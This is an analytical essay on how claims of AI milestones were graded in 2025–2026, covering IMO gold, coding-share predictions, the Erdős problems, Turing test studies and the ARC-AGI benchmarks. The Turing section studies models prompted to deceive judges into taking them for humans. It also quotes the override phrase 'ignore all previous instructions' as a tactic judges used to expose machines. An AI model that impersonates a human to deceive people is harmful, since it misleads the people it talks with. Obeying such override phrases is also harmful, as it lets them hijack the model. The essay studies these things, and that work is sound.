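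The mathematician Terence Tao doubted that anyone could compare such scores with each other or with the students'. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes his list of changes that would make the Olympiad easier for a team of students. Their leader might let all six work on a problem together, hint at promising approaches, or submit only the best of six answers. If they did badly, the leader might withdraw them without telling anyone they had taken part. Tao named no company and said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results unless the developers had disclosed their methods before the contest.

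Some of the advantages on Tao's list clearly applied. Gemini explored many solutions in parallel, and Google had given it good solutions to other problems and general hints on Olympiad questions. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with almost every advantage on the list. That is a good argument against the view that the help explains the medals. Tao's point is still a reason not to rank one laboratory above another, or say that either system was as good as a particular student.

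Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) accepts the medals too but doubts that they showed much progress. It argues that AI could already solve problems as hard as the five that both systems solved, and that the sixth was far harder than anything AI had managed. Epoch had explained before the contest what the results might show, so it didn't invent this argument afterwards to discount a pass. The argument concerns how much the 2025 exam could measure, and it would apply equally if both systems had missed gold by a point. Gold-level work has since spread beyond the companies' private models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how to train Nemotron, an open model, for Olympiad mathematics.

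### How to grade a forecast of 16%

Years earlier, two AI safety researchers had estimated the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025.

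The wording left room for argument, and traders on a prediction market about the forecast debated what would count. One argued that if a new model could solve the 2024 problems without having seen them, the two men should call the matter settled "at least in spirit". Paul Christiano replied that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest. Before that contest began, he posted detailed terms on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to finish within four and a half hours a day, and its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems or make a hundred attempts and report the best. Partial answers earned nothing. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

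Google's result counts under those terms, and OpenAI's very probably does too. Christiano had allowed a system to generate many candidate proofs and choose one automatically, so using parallel search did not disqualify a system. He had also excluded silver medals in advance, which kept the 2024 result from causing a dispute.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the gold medal as a forecast by Yudkowsky and grades it a "hit". That is too generous, because someone who gives an event a 16% chance expects it not to happen. Yudkowsky said "at least" 16%, but Christiano later wrote that, after emailing Yudkowsky, he was treating the figure as a flat 16%. Yudkowsky earned credit for being less surprised than Christiano, which the two had a way to measure.

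Christiano's method compares the probabilities the two men gave to the outcome that occurred. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit when an AI won gold. A person who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome. Christiano accepted a reader's objection that doubling anyone's weight over one question was too much, given how little thought either man had put into the question.

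In a second forecast, Christiano gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. To prevent arguments, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In those cases it would be problem 3. The second exception applied in 2024, and Google's systems failed to solve problem 3. They did solve problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AI therefore didn't solve the hardest problem of 2024 as Christiano defined it, but it did achieve what the forecast was meant to cover, though perhaps not within the time limit. The 2025 contest was simpler to judge, since every model failed problem 6, as Ajeya Cotra noted on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

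### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months. The first deadline passed in September 2025.

Amodei named no company, so "the code" most naturally means software in general. AI was not writing 90% of that in September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as missed. In October Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies Anthropic works with. This narrowed the prediction's scope. Anthropic is about the most favourable place to look, because it makes one of the leading coding models and its staff use it constantly. Amodei is unlikely to have proposed Anthropic as the test if it had lagged behind the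 rest of the industry.

That autumn, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, looked into the claim and concluded that the prediction had failed on a straightforward reading. Even for a single company, AI's share depends on what counts as code. Suppose programmers add 1,000 lines to a product in a week, 600 of them written by AI, and AI also writes 3,000 lines of scripts that people run once and delete. AI wrote 60% of the code added to the product but 90% of all the code written that week. Neither figure measures how much work the programmers saved, because deciding what to build and checking the result can take longer than typing the code.

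As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei was right about the direction and much closer than people who had dismissed the idea. But counting his prediction as correct on that basis would ignore its deadline, as in the "right but early" defence that Tetlock heard from political experts. AI's share of the code written at a laboratory is also not its share of all code. Amodei could have avoided the ambiguity in his wording. If he had said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic by September, Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing a count.

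### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

Bloom objected publicly. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement.

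GPT-5 had "found solutions" in the existing literature, but that meant the problems were not "previously unsolved". Asking Bloom what "open" meant would have prevented the mistake. Finding existing proofs is a different milestone from proving new theorems, though it also takes real skill, because a proof can go unnoticed for decades when its author used different terms or was working on a different question.

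The correction was sound, but AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, including some of the most famous. Anyone who took the deleted announcement as proof that language models could only look things up was shown to be wrong within about a year. In 2026, for example, an autonomous run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of a theorem, and mathematicians then reviewed and rewrote the proof for publication.

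Credit for AI results still needs to be checked problem by problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a collection of research-level results from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia. The collection comes with a note identifying two results that Aletheia did not produce.

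## The GPT-4.5 Turing test result and its readings, 2025–2026

In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, announced that language models had passed the Turing test. The fullest account of the experiment is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They made every judge choose which of two chat partners was human, which avoided a problem from 2014, when Eugene Goostman's score depended on how the organisers counted undecided judges. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, judges chose it over the real person in 73% of games. People still disagree about whether it passed, mostly because they judge the same numbers by different standards.

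### The experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine. After up to five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human, how confident they were, and why. Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' replies so that their speed wouldn't reveal which witness was the machine. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

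The *no-persona* prompt contained only a statement that the model was in a Turing test, an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, some recent news, and the instructions that the human witnesses had received. The *persona* prompt added an instruction to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona in a pilot study of five prompts and seven models. They included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a weak program.

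A system's *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human:

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

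The students were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. Even so, they usually picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student.

When a judge compares two witnesses, one human and one machine, every vote for the machine is a vote against the person, so 50% means a tie. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier study by Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which is close to chance, but they took real people for humans 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore did significantly worse than people, despite the title. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators caught the machine more than 90% of the time.

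### Arguing from a null result

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't reliably tell it from a person, which in practice means that its win rate is not significantly below 50%. By this standard, every machine would have passed if all the interrogators had tossed coins. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford pointed out this weakness in the Turing test in 1995, and Microsoft's 2018 definition of parity in translation has it too.

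Interrogators identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing at random. The set-up could therefore expose a poor imitation, but that doesn't show it could expose a good one with small flaws. Among the online participants, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42%, which was not significantly below half. If it had won the same share of twice as many games, 64 of 152, it would have failed. Similarly, LLaMa with the persona won 45% of its 108 games against students, but its true rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 55%.

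GPT-4.5's pass with the persona doesn't depend on the null result, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. But if interrogators judged the machine to be the human nearly three times out of four, it must differ from the people in some way. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem in a chat, so one person could beat another in most games, and a machine only has to seem more human than most people do. This is a good defence of calling the result a pass, but "indistinguishable" describes LLaMa's 56% better than GPT-4.5's 73%.

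### What changed in the 2026 version

The preprint was titled *Large language models pass the Turing test*. The version that the journal PNAS published on 19 May 2026 replaced "the Turing test" with "a standard three-party Turing test", and its abstract specified that the systems passed "when suitably prompted". The following month, Rao (2026) covered the study for The Week under the headline *AI has passed the Turing test*, which included neither qualification.

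The journal version also adds an experiment with 15-minute chats. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. In 396 games with 205 online participants, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Interrogators couldn't finish early, and the chats had nearly three times as many messages as before.

GPT-5's lead over people was only just significant after a statistical correction (p = 0.05), so the evidence for its pass is weaker than for GPT-4.5's. Its win rate was also lower than GPT-4.5's 76%, but the extra ten minutes may not explain the drop, because the model had changed too. The win rate of LLaMa, the only language model that played at both lengths, fell from 65% to 56% among online participants, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

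### The same numbers under other standards

Interrogators were right 64% of the time when GPT-4.5 had no persona, so even this version fulfils Turing's forecast that they would be right at most 70% of the time.

| Standard | GPT-4.5, persona | LLaMa, persona | GPT-4.5, no persona | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast: interrogators right at most 70% of the time | meets it | meets it | meets it overall, but not among students | misses it |
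| Jones and Bergen's pass: win rate not significantly below 50% | passes | passes | passes online, fails among students | fails |
| Better than people: win rate significantly above 50% | passes | passes online only | fails | fails |

The forecast set a very low bar. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games against online participants, two short of the 22 needed to hold them to the 70% accuracy Turing expected against the computers of 2000. ELIZA's overall win rate of 23% is also close to what Goostman would probably have scored in 2014 if its judges had been forced to choose. These results came 25 years after the date in the forecast, so anyone who now counts it as correct is accepting that it came true late.

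Turing's actual criterion compares the machine's success rate with men's in the man–woman game, which Jones and Bergen didn't run. GPT-4.5 with the persona would probably meet the criterion anyway, because men would have to fool interrogators in about three quarters of games to do better. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators in 36% of games, which could be above or below the men's rate.

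Under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, the computer has to convince two of three judges in two-hour interviews. If GPT-4.5 convinced each judge independently 73% of the time, it would win the vote in 82% of trials. GPT-5, with a rate of 59%, would win in 63%. These calculations are generous because they assume that a model could keep up its win rate for eight times as long as the longest chats in the study. They also ignore that a Kurzweil–Kapor judge may call all four candidates human, while an interrogator in the study had to pick one of two. The computer would also have to pass the ranking, so the results make a win for Kurzweil look plausible but don't show that any model would get through a session.

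### Which objections are older than the result

Gary Marcus responded to the preprint in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, where he credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out problems in its details. Marcus accepts that the new models are better than earlier chatbots. But he considers the bar "artificially low", and writes that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours.

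The complaint that the chats are too short is much older than GPT-4.5, since Kurzweil and Kapor ruled out short chats in 2002. Jones and Bergen respond to it with the 15-minute experiment, and suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass.

Marcus had also complained about untrained judges in 2014, when he wrote in The New Yorker that Goostman's evasions became obvious once you understood how such a program worked. But Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator. Jones and Bergen also found that participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not significantly better at spotting them. Frequent use of ChatGPT is not training in how to detect it, however. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. The few who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions were right most often, though they may have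 been better interrogators anyway. Still, a trained judge would know to try these tactics, and Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts, paying for correct answers and letting people practise.

Marcus's main objection, that the test measures human gullibility instead of intelligence, has been in print for decades. He quotes Hayes and Ford's 1995 verdict that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence", and he made much the same point about Goostman. In 2014 he proposed a replacement, a "comprehension challenge" in which a system would watch a television programme and answer questions about it. He therefore didn't change his standard after GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. However, nobody had fully built his replacement when he wrote, so it couldn't yet be used to assess systems.

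He overstates one piece of evidence when he writes that ChatGPT without the persona "gets beaten by ELIZA". That model was GPT-4o, which scored 21% to ELIZA's 23%, effectively a tie. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 36%, ahead of ELIZA, but the difference was not significant.

Jones and Bergen largely concede the point about intelligence. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and most often cited a witness's writing style to explain their verdicts. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues,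 2026), a much larger study published in Nature Human Behaviour in October, supports this reading. It compared 37 AI systems on six tasks, from captioning pictures to conversation, and found almost no correlation between a system's skill at imitating people and its performance on conventional measures.

Other writers have drawn the wider conclusion anyway. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), which reproduces a comment from Nature, treats Turing's game as a question about "flexible, general cognitive competence" and says that the answer now "looks like 'yes'". By contrast, CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August article in Science that calls for an end to measuring AI by its ability to imitate, match or replace people. This continues the argument that Hayes and Ford were making 30 years ago, though its timing, a year after a pass, could make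 it look as if the standard had been raised.

### The persona prompt

Only the objection to the prompt is partly new. Marcus says that GPT-4.5 had to be "coached". Critics had complained in 2014 that Goostman's persona excused its mistakes, but no one could have objected then to a paragraph of instructions that makes a failing model pass.

Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs instructions, and that a language model without any would fail simply because it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could train the same behaviour into a model, leaving no prompt to object to. Jones and Bergen also argue that tricks alone can't win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person.

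The last argument is the weakest. An interrogator who takes slang as a sign of a human will pick the witness who uses more of it, and the prompt had told the model to use slang. The human witnesses got no similar advice. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Choosing the persona in a pilot study was fair, since the main study used new games. But the system that passed was GPT-4.5 with a prompt written by two researchers who had spent years studying how machines get caught. Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but are less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

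A newer model seems to have that ability. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland in May 2026. They gave it the same description of the experiment as the human participants and asked it to write its own prompt. They preregistered a prediction that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

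Each of the 36 judges questioned a person and the model, with no time limit. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, although each judge asked only about five questions. Seventeen judges identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. The model passed by the standard the researchers had registered, which was that the judges' accuracy be no better than chance.

Segersven and Henttonen had predicted the opposite, which counts in the result's favour. But this is another null result, from a much smaller study. Their data would also fit judges who are right about two times in three, and the study didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check whether the judges could detect one. The researchers also added an instruction of their own to the model's prompt, telling it to use roughly as many words as the person had.

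Judges were wrong most often when they relied on language. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judgments based on such cues were wrong more often than right. Judges who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Are the texts alike, or do people miss the difference?

A pass could mean that the machine writes as people do, or that it writes differently and the judges don't notice. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities. They collected people's and GPT models' explanations of short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. More than 3,800 people then saw pairs of explanations, one human and one AI, and had to tell them apart.

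A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. The greater length of GPT-4's answers had been the biggest clue, which suggests that the Finnish instruction about word counts removed a useful clue. People did better than chance against both models, but less well against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. On a scale where zero means guessing, they scored 0.77 when picking out GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when picking out the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks.

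Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators to find the human. If the same gap exists in live chats, asking them to find the machine instead might have lowered the win rates, even though the two questions are logically equivalent with only two witnesses. Nobody has checked this, and written answers about stories are very different from a conversation with someone trying to fool you.

Zhang and colleagues likewise found that simple AI judges were better than people at telling human responses from AI ones. The comparison is weak because the researchers had trained most of these judges on labelled examples, while the people had no training. When a program got only as many examples as people had seen in one experiment, people beat it on estimating colours, but it did better on two other visual tasks. In the study's live test, interrogators always identified GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not reliably identify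 LLaMa-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots without special training identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

### "The" Turing test

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that the question of whether language models have passed *the* Turing test is badly formed, because there are only various Turing-like tests. He thinks it would be better to ask whether any system has consistently passed many of them before many judges.

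The tests of 2026 vary in both format and result. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, where everyone, including the models, had to say who was human. They conclude that people still "sometimes" mistake the models for humans, a more modest finding than Jones and Bergen's. The company Tavus made a much stronger claim in October, when it announced that its model Griffin-Lite was the first to pass a "video Turing test". According to 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, 26 of 54 people took the model for a real person after a one-minute video call. The report says only that a "considerable proportion" must be fooled for a pass, and doesn't say how many people would have judged an actual person to be real. The model's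 48% therefore can't be read as a near-tie with people, just as GPT-4's 54% couldn't.

Rapaport also distinguishes between *credulous* judges, ordinary people having a friendly conversation, and *incredulous* ones, experts who probe aggressively and can tell the machine from a human. This explains why Marcus and a newspaper reader might reach opposite verdicts after using the same chatbot. But Rapaport defines incredulous judges as people who succeed in spotting the machine, so researchers would need a controlled test to find out whether experts can do so with current models.

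Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. They can do that without any test, for example by accepting an AI-written answer at the top of a search page. Turing had expected that by 2000 people would speak freely of machines thinking. Rapaport thinks the use of words has changed but educated opinion has not yet caught up. Marcus, for example, would probably still contradict someone who said in 2026 that GPT-4.5 could think.

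## The ARC benchmarks and their passing scores, 2019–2026

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, called the Turing test a "red herring" in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) because it leaves the verdict to human judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. He proposed a definition and a test, ARC, which is now in its third version. AI systems have matched people on all three versions, at least by some human baseline, and each time the test's creators have said that AGI had not arrived. They had written down much of their position in advance, although their responses look like raising the bar.

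### Learning instead of skill

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. Suppose two people practise an unfamiliar card game until they win half their hands, and one needs ten rounds while the other needs ten thousand. They are now equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently. A benchmark that measures only skill would give them the same score, and developers could achieve a high score on it by using enough training data.

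This definition gives Chollet an unusual explanation of the AI effect. Since nobody is born knowing chess, playing it well shows a general ability to learn in a person but not in a machine. On this view, people who stop calling a chess program intelligent are correcting an inference that held only for people. Critics can use this defence only if they apply it to every skill, including those that machines still lack. Chollet does, writing that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range.

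François Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. A typical puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or by extending a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with the right size and the right colour in every square. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The puzzles require no language or facts, only basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry.

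Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, with a scope "close to that of human cognition". He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would carry over to broader abilities. He also acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, that the puzzles might allow unintelligent shortcuts, and that it might be better to let the test-taker experiment and to measure how much feedback it needed.

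### o3 and the first version

ARC-AGI-1 resisted language models for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results. ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmark and its competitions. At OpenAI's direction, it tested o3 with two amounts of computing power, the larger about 172 times the smaller:

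| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize doesn't publish the "semi-private" puzzles, but it has to send them to companies' servers to test their models. Only the cheaper run stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. The 87.5% score was above the 85% required for ARC Prize's grand prize, but the prize was for an efficient, open-source program, and o3 was neither efficient nor open-source. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. This was consistent with Chollet's 2019 rules, which assumed that test-takers would have access to those puzzles.

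Whether o3 matched human performance depends on which people it is compared with. The two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, well above o3. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, where o3 scored 82.8% even on the lower setting. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that about ten people tried each puzzle online, and that 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. This shows that people can solve ARC, but no individual in the study achieved that score.

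ARC Prize called o3 a genuine breakthrough and said that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. It also said that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI", a point it had "repeated dozens of times this year". It thought o3 was not AGI because the model still failed some very easy puzzles, and because early tests suggested that it might score under 30% on the upcoming second version of the benchmark, on which "a smart human" would score over 95%. Its general criterion was that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible".

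The forecast about o3 held up. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025 scored below 3% on the second version. However, this was a different model, with less computing power, from the one that scored 87.5% in the December test. Customers could not buy that earlier system. On the first version, the April model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On high, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles.

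### ARC-AGI-2 and the human panel

ARC Prize began work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, two years before o3, and launched it in March 2025. Its puzzles look the same as those in the first version but combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out.

The leaderboard's human scores of 98% for the first version and 100% for the second measure different things, according to the LessWrong post. The 98% was one person's score, while the 100% meant that at least two people, out of the nine or ten who typically tried each puzzle, had solved it at least in part. About 4.8 people on average succeeded on each of the 120 semi-private puzzles, so the average tester scored at most 53%. ARC Prize's prediction of over 95% was for a "smart" person, not an average one, but it still looks optimistic.

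AI reached the average tester's level around the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with extra software from Poetiq, at $31 per puzzle. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%, above the 85% required for the grand prize. No system has matched the panel's 100%, and perhaps no single person has either. A later comment on the LessWrong page predicted that no AI would ever score above 95%, but GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026.

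Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, by the criterion in the o3 post, "we have not yet achieved AGI". They also had reason to distrust high scores on both versions, because models had evidently seen a great deal of ARC material in training. Software represents the ten ARC colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think had matched each number to the right colour in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The private puzzles were similar enough to the public ones for this training to help, though Chollet and colleagues could not say how much it helped or whether developers had done it on purpose.

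### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which replaced the puzzles with 135 small games and adopted the interactive format that Chollet had suggested in 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty.

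*Action efficiency* is the number of moves a player needs to solve a game it hasn't seen before, compared with the number people need. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. An AI that finished every game but took twice as many moves as the baseline on every level would score 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a player who matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%. The length and expense of a player's thinking do not affect its score.

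To set the baseline, ARC Prize invited about 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among only the players who completed it.

This makes the baseline harder to beat than the phrase "median human" suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, and people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Only two of the 14 people who tried one game reached its end, so the baseline for its last level is based on those two people. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games again describes a panel's combined results. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3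 scores* estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The LessWrong user momom2 was harsher, calling the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" "basically p-hacking" in *momom2's Shortform*, on the grounds that the chosen measure guaranteed people a high score and penalized anything below it. The complaint about the human figure is fair. But the best model at launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so the gap would have been very large even with the average tester's score.

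ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could give a player an unbeatably low number of actions. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not ruin the score for an otherwise good game. Both changes made the test easier, but they added only about half a point to scores at the time. ARC Prize made them five months before any system came close to passing, so they were not regrading in anyone's favour.

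### Astra's two scores

A *harness* is the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and the way researchers test it. ARC Prize originally allowed no harness for official scores, apart from a minimal interface that was the same for every model, because it did not want to measure the human ingenuity that goes into a harness. It had some evidence that scores could reflect this ingenuity. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

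ARC Prize's minimal interface, now called the Standard harness, carries a model's visible reply forward to its next turn. The model can leave notes in that reply, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that its own products don't work this way, and turned on two settings that those products use. One retains the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, *compaction*, summarises the older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

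On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the 55 semi-private games, both with the Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, which uses the two settings from July:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
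| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter made more difference than the reasoning setting. It also lowered the cost of the best run from $26,098 to $18,817. That is still about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempt for a human tester, before bonuses.

ARC Prize had said in advance that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching or exceeding human action efficiency, averaged across private games it had never seen. Astra did this on the semi-private games with the adapter, but fell well short with the Standard harness. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

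I think the adapter should count. ARC Prize banned harnesses to keep people from supplying strategies, and the adapter contains none. People in the San Francisco sessions also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. But ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, which provides everything needed to solve the games. It now publishes both results with labels, which is more informative than replacing the original condition with the new one.

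The comparison that spread was misleading because the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, saying that it changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and did not target this benchmark. The technology site TNW repeated the comparison without that caveat, then corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the matched figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

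TNW's headline goes too far the other way. With the same two settings, Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Astra beat Sol by nearly 55 points with the Standard harness and apparently by at least as many with the adapter, so most of the improvement must come from the model. A harness that supplies more help can close the gap for other models too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, officially at 30.16%, scored 99.95% when it could write and run its own programs. But that result is for the public games, which ARC Prize doesn't use for official scores because developers can study them.

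ARC Prize also reported a mistake of its own. Before launch, its researchers had expected AI to remain less action-efficient than people, because even a system that solved a game would need far more exploration. Instead, they found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Unlike most of Tetlock's experts, the researchers did not claim that they had nearly been right.

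### OpenAI's revised launch figures

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down, and had it working again by late afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for Fortune:

| Figure | First copy | After republication | Fortune's report, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
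| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
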